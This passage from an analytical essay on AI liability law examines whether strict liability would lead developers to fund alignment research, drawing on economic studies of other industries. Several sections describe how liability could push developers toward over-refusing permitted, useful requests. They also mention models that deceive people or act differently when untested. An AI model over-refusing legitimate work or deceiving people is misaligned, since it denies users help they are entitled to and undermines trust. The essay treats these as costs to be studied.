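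A compulsory levy would deal with free riding more directly. A charge of $30 million on each of the five developers would pay for the catastrophic programme, and an independent body could choose the researchers and publish their findings. American cotton growers fund joint research and marketing through a compulsory charge on every bale. But the levy would give developers no reason to use the results, which may be expensive to implement or make a model slower. Strict liability would give them a reason, at least for harms they could afford to pay for, because a developer that ignored the findings would keep paying for injuries it could have prevented.

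## Cheaper ways to reduce a liability bill

A developer that expects to pay $1 billion a year for everyday harm will look for ways to lower the bill. It could fund research, but it could also refuse more requests, pass the cost on to its customers or hire better lawyers. Anything that lowers the bill makes research less valuable, because a programme that prevents a fifth of the harm saves a fifth of what the developer would otherwise pay. The $150 million everyday programme is worth funding only if the bill without it would be at least $750 million.

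Suppose each of the alternatives below cuts the bill by 30%.

| Response | Everyday harm per year | Damages the developer pays | What the programme would then save |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Refusing risky requests | $700 million | $700 million | $140 million |
| Contracts that make customers pay 30% of damages | $1 billion | $700 million | $140 million |
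| Lawyers who defeat 30% of claims | $1 billion | $700 million | $140 million |

After adopting any one of these three alternatives, the developer would not fund the research programme. If the refusals lost it $100 million in revenue, its total cost would be $800 million with the refusals alone, $950 million with the research alone, and $810 million with both. Of the three alternatives, only the refusals prevent any injuries, but all three save the developer the same amount in damages.

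### Refusing requests

Ramakrishnan imagines a user who asks a model for code that a criminal could also use to harm someone. Under strict liability, the developer pays if the user turns out to be a criminal, so it has a strong reason to refuse even though the user is probably honest. If one such request in a million leads to a $100,000 theft, the expected harm is 10 cents per request. A developer that earns 3 cents from answering will refuse, although the code may be worth $5 to an honest user. It could charge more for risky answers, but subscribers usually pay one price whatever they ask.

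Shavell and Weil would both keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change which requests the developer refuses. In the example, the developer would keep the subsidy and still save 7 cents by refusing. Only a subsidy for answering particular kinds of request would help, and legislators are unlikely to design one that precise.

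Under negligence, a jury can consider how useful the code is to honest people, and a judge can end the case before it reaches a jury. Courts sometimes rule that a defendant owed no duty of care because liability would hurt the wider community. The California Supreme Court did this in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a suit over a worker who caught COVID-19 on the job and infected his wife. Ramakrishnan thinks judges may need to dismiss many claims over AI misuse early, since the cost of lawsuits and the risk of mistaken verdicts could make developers too cautious even under negligence.

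Refusing a request prevents harm only if the user can't get the same help elsewhere. A thief who gets a rival's model to write the hacking code does just as much damage, but the first developer no longer pays for it. Refusals can also do harm, because network defenders need help finding the same flaws that attackers look for.

A developer that refuses many requests gains a new reason to fund research, because a model that could distinguish honest users from criminals would let it recover the revenue lost to refusals. But recovering $100 million of revenue wouldn't by itself justify a $150 million programme.

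### Waiting, or not releasing at all

A developer can avoid much more of the bill by keeping a model off the market. Releasing a model that causes $1 billion of everyday harm a year would cost the developer $1 billion a year in damages without the research programme. With the programme, damages and research would together cost $950 million a year. A developer that pays for all harm will release the model and fund the research if the model earns more than $950 million a year before these costs. If it earns less, the developer will shelve it, which prevents all $1 billion of harm without any research.

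If the developer shelves the model, strict liability would make people safer, which its supporters most want, but their prediction that it would fund alignment research would be wrong. Whether shelving the model is a good result depends on benefits that the developer doesn't collect. A model that earns $800 million might be worth $3 billion to its users. Under negligence, the developer would release the model if it expected a jury to find the release reasonable.

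A developer is more likely to fund research if it delays a release briefly than if it delays it permanently. If a model would earn $2 billion a year, each month of delay costs its developer about $167 million. A $150 million research programme that brought the release forward by a month would pay for itself even if it didn't reduce damages. But the developer could instead use the delay to run existing tests more thoroughly, or wait for someone else to publish a better method.

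Liability could also encourage a developer to take risks. Ramakrishnan points out that a company that has already caused more harm than it can pay for has a reason to take new risks before the court reaches a judgment, because only a very large success would keep it in business. He thinks a negligence rule might weaken this incentive, because the company could still win its case and further recklessness would hurt it with the jury.

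### Making customers pay

Software companies have long used contracts to avoid paying for harm their products cause. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by Dean Ball, describes the usual terms, which offer the software "as is" and disclaim all liability. Makers of physical goods once did the same, until courts stopped enforcing their disclaimers. Ball isn't sure how much longer this protection can last for AI, or whether it should.

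A disclaimer binds only the people who agreed to it, and the phishing victims didn't, so they could still sue the developer. The developer could then try to recover the money from its customer under an indemnity clause, in which the customer promises to reimburse it. Such a clause is worth more under strict liability than under negligence, because the developer would owe damages even if it had been careful. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void these clauses for the catastrophes it covers.

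An indemnity reduces harm only if the customer can prevent it, for instance by limiting what an agent may buy or whom it may email. But it may not discourage research if customers understand what they are signing. Customers who expect to reimburse $300 million a year will insist on paying $300 million less in fees. If the everyday programme cut their expected costs to $240 million, the developer could raise its fees by $60 million. Adding the $140 million it saved in damages gives the original $200 million. Small businesses probably can't estimate the risk this well, but they also have little money for reimbursements.

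Large technology companies sometimes take on their customers' risks instead. Cloud computing providers routinely indemnify customers for low-risk uses, according to Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball suggests building on this by having AI systems negotiate a contract for each business customer. The developer might accept much more of the risk from a florist than from a hospital, and developers that took part would be shielded from tort claims. He doesn't intend the scheme for catastrophes. The contracts would have to include compensation for bystanders, but bystanders would take no part in the negotiations, so developers' incentive to study harm to them would depend on the minimum terms legislators set.

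### Moving abroad, and asking for a cap

Weil accepts that a strong liability law in one country could drive AI development to others. A developer that moved would still owe damages for injuries in the first country, but victims might struggle to collect if it had few assets there. He suggests treaties under which each country's courts would enforce the other's judgments.

Moving the researchers and data centres wouldn't help much against everyday claims. A developer that sells to Americans has American revenue, and a court can order its customers to pay the victims instead of the developer. Moving assets would help more against claims for a catastrophe. If the developer put $200 billion of its $500 billion beyond the reach of American courts, the catastrophic programme would save it $60 million a year instead of $100 million. The move wouldn't change the chance of a disaster. A careless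 developer would gain from it under negligence too, but a careful one would have less reason to make it.

Developers could also ask legislators for protection from lawsuits. Ball notes that COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and internet platforms all have some, and he would consider a similar bargain for AI. In one version, developers would accept a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration in return for immunity or firm limits on what they owe. In another, a company that followed the industry's best practices would be safe from lawsuits.

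A limit on a developer's total payments could remove its reason to do research. If Congress capped them at $500 million a year, the developer would pay $500 million whether its models did $1 billion of harm or $800 million, so the everyday programme would save it nothing. A $50 million lobbying campaign with a one in five chance of winning this cap would save an expected $100 million for each year the cap lasted. Many states instead limit individual awards. If such limits halved the average award, the programme would still save $100 million, which is less than it costs.

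Immunity for following best practices would bring back the main weakness of a negligence rule, since a developer would gain nothing by looking for methods the standard didn't yet require.

Strict liability makes any of these protections more valuable to careful developers, which gives them more reason to lobby for one. California has already moved away from liability. Developers loudly opposed SB 1047, a bill that would have made them liable for some catastrophes, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The law he signed a year later mostly requires disclosure. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, it caps financial penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people.

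### What cyber insurance paid for

Data breaches offer evidence that liability can increase spending on lawyers while doing little for safety. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal information, and many of the people notified sued. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 Ponemon Institute study that put the average breached company's legal costs at $1.07 million, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating the breach and $170,000 for notifying people.

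Insurers began selling policies to cover the legal costs. Government officials hoped these insurers would also make companies improve their security, and in 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to help the market grow. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to strengthen security. The Ponemon figures are weaker evidence for this than they may look. They cover only what companies spent because of a breach, so they don't show that companies spent more on lawyers than on preventing breaches.

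*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) provides more direct evidence from 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. American law keeps many communications between a lawyer and a client out of court, and can also protect an investigator's work if a lawyer hired the investigator. Insurers therefore brought in lawyers as soon as a customer reported a breach. By 2020, outside lawyers were directing 49% of the investigations conducted by CrowdStrike, a large security company.

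All 23 lawyers interviewed said they didn't always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half told them not to as standard practice. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked him for a formal report in less than 5% of cases. Several lawyers said they had become more cautious since 2020, when a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over such a report.

Some lawyers also kept security recommendations off paper. One explained that if investigators listed nine improvements and the company made only three, victims of a later breach could point to the other six. Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report if the company had good security, so the worst failures were the least likely to be documented. Insurers wanted to know which safeguards worked, but they almost never saw the reports that did exist.

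Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews like these can't establish how common the practices are or prove what causes them. They also didn't measure whether companies that avoided reports suffered more breaches afterwards. But lawyers, whom one might expect to defend the practice, mostly agreed that it had downsides for security.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave similarly, by hiring lawyers and requiring "symbolic safeguards" that look good in court. Trout agrees that insurers sometimes find lawyers a safer investment than accident prevention, but he thinks strict liability would help. A damaging report matters most when a company can avoid damages by showing that it was careful. Under strict liability, the company owes damages even if it was careful, so its insurer has less to gain from hiding the report and more to gain from preventing the next incident. He cites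 workers' compensation, which American states introduced in the 1910s to make employers pay for workplace injuries without proof of fault. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

Trout's argument probably applies better to data breaches and factory accidents than to AI. People usually know whose computers the hackers entered or whose machine crushed a worker's hand, so much of the remaining dispute is about fault. Even under strict liability, many AI cases would involve a dispute over whether the model caused the injury. If the developer in the running example spent $100 million on lawyers who defeated 30% of claims, it would be $200 million better off, four times its net gain from the everyday programme. The lawyers could do this without discussing whether the developer had been careful.

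Trout and colleagues propose that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and that governments make companies disclose severe AI incidents. The first proposal depends on developers having insurers. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies, according to an April 2026 report by The Information described in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

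### Evidence a developer would rather not have

A developer can also lower its expected payments by not finding out what its models do. This doesn't prevent any harm and may increase it, because the developer can't fix problems it hasn't found.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes it more expensive for a developer to learn that its model causes harm. A victim may then need to prove only causation to win. If a series of frauds cost $400 million and victims had a 40% chance of proving that the developer's model was responsible, an internal study that raised this chance to 80% would add $160 million to the developer's expected damages under strict liability. If victims also had to prove carelessness and had a 50% chance of doing so, the study would add only $80 million.

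Some alignment research could increase the damages a developer owes. An interpretability method that showed why a model sent a fraudulent email could give the victim's lawyers the proof of causation they lacked. The developer would have to weigh the damages it might avoid by fixing the fault against those it might owe for past frauds.

The same problem gives developers a reason to publish a model's weights, since attacks that use a downloaded model are harder to trace. Suppose releasing a model through the developer's own servers would lead to $1 billion of harm, 80% of it traceable, while publishing the weights would lead to $1.2 billion, half of it traceable. Under strict liability, the developer would owe $800 million for the safer release and $600 million for the riskier one.

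The difficulty of tracing attacks also helps the developer under negligence. But if a jury would find the safer release reasonable and the other negligent, the developer would owe nothing for the safer release and $600 million for the other. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability removes this reason to choose the safer release. A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up much of the revenue from selling access to it, so few would do it only to avoid lawsuits.

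Supporters of strict liability can reply that it removes a different reason for developers to stay ignorant of dangers. Under negligence, a developer could lose a case it would otherwise have won because a memo shows that executives knew about a danger. Under strict liability, it owes compensation with or without the memo, so its staff can investigate and write down what they know a little more freely. Ramakrishnan considers this a partial solution at most, because evidence of bad conduct can still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering.

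Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of harm. In the chatbot suicide cases, families often already have the conversations, so the developer can do little to hide the model's role, and strict liability would make internal research less legally risky for the developer. In an anonymous cyberattack, the developer's own records may be the only link to its model, so strict liability would make the developer more reluctant to keep or study them.

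Negligence suits also uncover information that the public can use. The complaint in *Raine* alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to release GPT-4o a day before Google's competing model. Victims who didn't have to prove fault would have less reason to look for such facts, although the prospect of punitive damages would still give them some. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that damage to a company's reputation often deters misconduct more than the money it loses in court.

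Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that harm someone and failed to take reasonable steps to discover the incident, didn't disclose it, or hadn't hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable for not having hired evaluators. These penalties would give developers a reason to pay for evaluation, but he doubts that any liability rule can fully offset the advantages of ignorance. He would also require developers by law to investigate their models' risks and have outsiders check the work before anyone is hurt.

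### When adding a safeguard adds liability

*Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that one form of strict liability could penalise companies for adding safety measures. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines malfunctions and manufacturing defects as departures from the product's intended design, so strict liability applies to both.

This works well enough for an airbag. The manufacturer intends it to inflate in response to particular physical triggers, so if it does that and a passenger still gets hurt, it hasn't malfunctioned. Developers usually give an AI safety measure a goal instead, such as filtering out harmful content. Every harmful answer that gets past the filter then departs from what the developer intended, however good the filter is. Geistfeld calls the resulting liability a "perfection tax".

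A developer whose models do $100 million of harm could install a $5 million filter that prevents 80% of it. If courts treat each remaining failure as a malfunction, the developer will owe $20 million in damages, or $25 million including the filter. Without the filter, victims usually have to point to a reasonable alternative design to win. If they would win less than 25% of the time, the developer would expect to owe less than $25 million, so it saves money by leaving the filter out.

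The problem comes from applying strict liability to some failures and a more lenient rule to others. A developer that had to pay for all harm would owe $100 million without the filter, so it would install it. Even under the mixed rule, a developer that left out a well-known filter would probably lose more than a quarter of its cases, because victims could name the filter as the reasonable alternative. They would find it much harder to blame a developer for leaving out a filter that no other company had built. The perfection tax would therefore fall most heavily on new safety measures, including those from alignment research.

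Courts may never impose the tax, since they could treat a filter's failures as design problems. Geistfeld would avoid the tax by asking whether the filter performed more dangerously than consumers expected. Adequately warned consumers don't expect a filter to catch everything, so a single failure wouldn't automatically count as a malfunction. A developer could then sometimes protect itself from liability by improving its warnings instead of its filter. That would be much cheaper, but it wouldn't help a bystander who never saw the warnings.

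## What liability did to research in other industries

No frontier developer has yet worked under general strict liability, so nobody has measured its effect on alignment research. But economists have studied how research in other American industries changed when companies or their customers faced more liability. Most of the evidence comes from manufacturers in the early 1980s and from makers of medical devices since then.

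Little of that liability was strict, because product liability has moved towards a negligence standard for designs and warnings, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes. Most of the studies therefore compare higher and lower levels of liability, and can't show what happens when courts no longer require proof of fault.

Arce's doctoral dissertation, *The impact of changing liability standards on new product introduction* (1988), comes closest to testing the effect of a switch to strict liability. It examined two rulings that moved liability from consumers to producers. In *Henningsen* (1960), New Jersey's highest court held a carmaker liable for a crash even though the sales contract disclaimed nearly all liability. In *Greenman* (1963), California's highest court held a power tool maker strictly liable to a man hit on the head by a flying piece of wood. Arce found that the shift reduced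 both research spending and the number of new products.

Arce's finding is the opposite of what Weil predicts for AI, but the evidence is weak. Arce had figures only for whole industries, and much else changed in the 1960s. He also counted all research together, so safety research could have grown while the total shrank.

### More research, up to a point

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, used data from 1980 to 1984 to examine how research spending by large manufacturers in several industries varied with what they paid for product liability insurance. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, for example from 2% to 2.3%. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were redesigning products to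 avoid lawsuits over their design.

Viscusi and Moore counted all research, so the 15% may include work that had nothing to do with safety. The cause could also run the other way, since companies that do a lot of research may attract more lawsuits. Viscusi notes in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that industries with rapid technological change have high liability costs relative to sales, and he accepts that it is hard to tell which causes which.

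At very high liability costs, the relationship reversed, and more liability went with less research. Viscusi attributes this to companies withdrawing products or deciding not to launch them. The drug company G. D. Searle, for example, spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four lawsuits over its Copper-7 contraceptive device, according to Viscusi. The device brought in only $11 million a year, so Searle stopped selling it.

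A simple model helps explain both halves of this result. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, imagine a company deciding how hard to work on a replacement for its current product. In slightly different notation from theirs, its best level of effort is

x = (b<sub>new</sub> − b<sub>old</sub>) + (r<sub>old</sub> − r<sub>new</sub>) × L

When an injury costs a company more, including lawyers, staff time and lost reputation, the company works harder on a new product if it is safer than the old one and less hard if it is riskier. Liability can therefore redirect research towards safety without changing the total amount.

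The formula assumes that the company will keep selling the old product no matter how much money it loses. The reversal appears once the company can withdraw that product. Suppose the developer in the running example earns $1.5 billion a year from its models before damages, and the $150 million everyday programme would cut the $1 billion of harm they cause by a fifth. Legal fees and punitive damages can make the developer pay more than the harm amounts to.

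| Developer's bill per $1 of harm | Yearly profit without the research | Yearly profit with it, before its cost | What the research is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $1 billion | $1.1 billion | $100 million |
| $1.00 | $500 million | $700 million | $200 million |
| $1.50 | $0 | $300 million | $300 million |
| $1.70 | $0 (models withdrawn) | $140 million | $140 million |
| $1.90 | $0 (models withdrawn) | $0 (models withdrawn) | $0 |

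The developer funds the programme only in the second and third rows. Above $1.50, it would withdraw the unimproved models anyway, so the research is worth only what the safer models would earn, which falls as liability rises.

The largest developers are probably far from this point for everyday harm. Searle's legal costs came to 14% of the Copper-7's sales, while $1 billion is about 2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A start-up facing the same kinds of claims with much less revenue could easily be past this point.

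Economists disagree about how to interpret these findings. Galasso and Luo cite Viscusi and Moore's average result against the common view that liability discourages innovation. Viscusi emphasises the reversal and thinks American courts are too hostile to new technology. He also cites Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who linked limits on liability to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, not counting car accidents. Trout considers the literature mixed, with some studies finding that more liability does little or nothing for product safety.

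### Doctors who wanted safer devices

Liability can also affect research by changing what customers buy. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2016) studied state laws that cap damages for pain and suffering, which reduce a doctor's expected loss from a malpractice suit. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 states introduced, removed or changed such caps. They compared medical device patenting by each state's inventors when the state had a cap and when it did not, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

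Medical device patenting was about 14% lower when a state capped damages, or roughly four fewer patents a year out of 28 at the median. The effect was strongest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and small in dentistry and optics. Caps had no detectable effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments, so a general change in the states' economies is a less likely explanation.

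Galasso and Luo suggest that doctors who fear lawsuits buy equipment that makes injuries less likely, and inventors respond to that demand. When doctors have less to fear, they buy less of it. But the study counts all medical device patents, so it doesn't show directly that safety research fell. Also, the liability was for negligence by the people using the devices. The closest AI equivalents of these users are the business customers in Tsoy's model, who pay more for a safer AI model even when the developer isn't liable.

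### Suppliers who stopped selling

The strongest evidence that liability can suppress innovation comes from jaw implants. A company called Vitek made the leading implant in the 1980s, until surgeons found that it was breaking up inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost over $40 million, compared with total revenue of a few thousand dollars from the implants.

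After lawsuits over jaw and breast implants, DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for other implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

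This study also counts all patents rather than safety research. The suppliers were reacting more to legal costs and uncertainty than to strict liability. Galasso and Luo found no significant change in patents on the polymers, so there is no sign that the lawsuits made suppliers look for safer materials. Implants were such a small part of their business that it was cheaper to leave that market.

Galasso and Luo think the same could happen in AI, where large companies supply general-purpose inputs to many small ones. A frontier developer might refuse to sell to medical start-ups, for example, if patients could sue it whenever a start-up went bankrupt. But a developer can't abandon its whole business the way DuPont abandoned implants. For risks that come with every use of a model, such as an agent that deceives people, it would have to improve the model, pay the damages or close.

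A start-up developer could also be in Vitek's position. If it went bankrupt after an accident, victims might sue the companies that sold it chips and computing power. Those suppliers might then demand better safeguards from small developers or stop serving the riskiest ones.

### Radiation scanners after the overdoses

*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) separates research that reduces risk from other research, unlike the three studies by Viscusi, Moore, Galasso and Luo described so far. In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. Newspapers found more cases, and patients and doctors became much more worried about radiation.

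Galasso and Luo identified eight patent categories for controlling radiation or protecting people from it, and compared them with 132 categories covering other features of the same kinds of machine. From 2010 to 2015, each safety category gained about 1.8 more patents a year than expected from the comparison, an increase of roughly 110%. Some of that difference could come from companies moving researchers away from other features. The increase was between 36% and 87% when they compared the safety categories with different medical devices instead.

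Some of the new technology was simple, such as alerts for high doses. Manufacturers also revived a method of constructing images that the industry had shelved decades earlier. It was slower and gave poorer pictures, but it allowed much lower doses than adjusting the existing machines could. So demand for safety can lead companies to do difficult research as well as add obvious safeguards. However, the manufacturers already had a promising method to return to, and alignment researchers may not.

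The scandal did not change any liability rule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, concluded that the manufacturers had broken none of its regulations, and the Los Angeles hospital had itself chosen the wrong settings. Galasso and Luo attribute the research mainly to hospitals' greater willingness to replace old scanners with safer ones. This shows that companies can redirect research when customers want safety, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do so to protect phishing victims, who buy nothing from the developer.

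### Device makers facing mass lawsuits

The most recent study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2024, published in a journal in 2026), is the most relevant to Weil's argument because it covers lawsuits against the product's manufacturers and examines safety separately. It followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass lawsuits, which included more than 215,000 individual cases in total.

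During the lawsuits, which typically lasted about seven years, a defendant was around 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the category under litigation. Competitors selling the same kind of device also became less likely to apply, by about half as much. Applications recovered within about two years after the litigation ended.

Research didn't slow down in the same way. Overall patenting stayed steady or rose, and the companies shifted towards patents whose titles or abstracts mentioned safety, reliability, errors or failures. Devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits had fewer reports of death and injury. Galasso and Luo didn't know how often doctors used each device, so they couldn't calculate injury rates. Doctors may also have kept the new devices away from their sickest patients.

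This looks similar to Weil's prediction that developers would release products more slowly and do more safety research. But the additional safety patenting stopped when the lawsuits did. The companies may also have delayed new devices because a plaintiff can sometimes use a safer redesign as evidence that the original was defective. And the lawsuits arose under ordinary product liability, which is not truly strict.

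This study doesn't measure how companies respond to lawsuits they expect but haven't yet faced, and a strict liability statute would work mostly through such expectations. The evidence on them comes from Viscusi and Moore's data on insurance costs and from malpractice caps, and both suggest that companies do more research when they expect more liability.

### What patents leave out

The Galasso and Luo studies all use patents to measure innovation, but much alignment research produces nothing that anyone could patent. A developer may publish a training method or keep it secret rather than patent it. A finding that a popular safety technique doesn't work could save other researchers years, but nobody can patent it.

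Repeating these studies on AI companies could therefore miss most of the effect. Galasso and Luo checked some of their results against FDA records of new devices. For instance, applications for radiation scanners rose by about 30% after the overdoses. AI has no comparable record, so economists would need something like the audited reports on computing power that Lifland proposes.

Patent counts can also misrepresent the value of research. The malpractice caps had no detectable effect on the patents that later inventors cited most, so the 14% fall may have included few important inventions. In the lawsuit study, a company under scrutiny may have had its lawyers use the word "safety" more often in patents it would have filed anyway.

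Patents also matter because a company that can stop rivals copying a safer design can charge more for it, as Galasso and Luo point out in *Punishing Robots*. Device makers often had this protection when they responded to liability. General alignment methods are harder to protect, so the same liability would probably increase research less in AI than it did in medicine.

### How much of this applies to frontier AI

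For everyday harm, the evidence moderately supports the premise that a company can gain enough from preventing injuries to cover the cost of the research. It is much less clear that the company will choose research over its other options. Searle stopped selling its product, DuPont dropped its customers, and device makers held back new models while doing more safety research. Cyber insurers mostly hired lawyers, and the companies behind the chatbots in the suicide cases mostly added safeguards.

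AI developers also have less time to respond. The fall in patents after malpractice caps came mostly after five years, and the rise in radiation safety patents became statistically significant only in 2013. A frontier developer may replace its model several times in five years. Device makers could keep selling an old product while they waited for a lawsuit to end, but an AI developer that held back new models for seven years would lose most of its customers. Competition might therefore make AI developers less willing than device makers to delay new products, and more interested in fixes they can install immediately.

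The small number of frontier developers could help liability encourage alignment research. After the radiation scandal, the largest manufacturers increased their share of the new inventions, presumably because they could afford the research and use it in the many machines they sold. But the small number of developers will also make the effect of any AI liability law hard to measure. Galasso and Luo could compare dozens of companies or states, whereas a federal law would apply to every American frontier developer at once, leaving none to compare.

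AI developers also know much less than medical device makers about the harm their products cause. Device makers and hospitals sent the FDA 10.7 million reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths for its public database between 1997 and 2020. For two decades the agency also let some manufacturers file reports in a separate, unpublished database. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as published reports increased, but not as unpublished ones did. AI developers have no similar duty to report every injury publicly, so strict liability might produce fewer claims, and less research, than it would in medicine.

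None of these studies tests whether alignment research works. The scanner manufacturers knew that a lower dose would make their machines safer, and they could measure the dose. Nobody can yet measure nearly as well how honest a model is when it isn't being tested. Weil also wants AI developers to pay for all the harm they cause, which none of the companies in these studies did.

The studies also include no harm nearly as large as the $5 trillion disaster. Claims against Vitek exceeded its assets, but its victims could also seek compensation from DuPont, which could have paid the claims if it had lost. The reversal that Viscusi and Moore found is a different problem, because it comes from companies that expect to pay and therefore withdraw their products, whereas a judgment-proof developer may keep selling.
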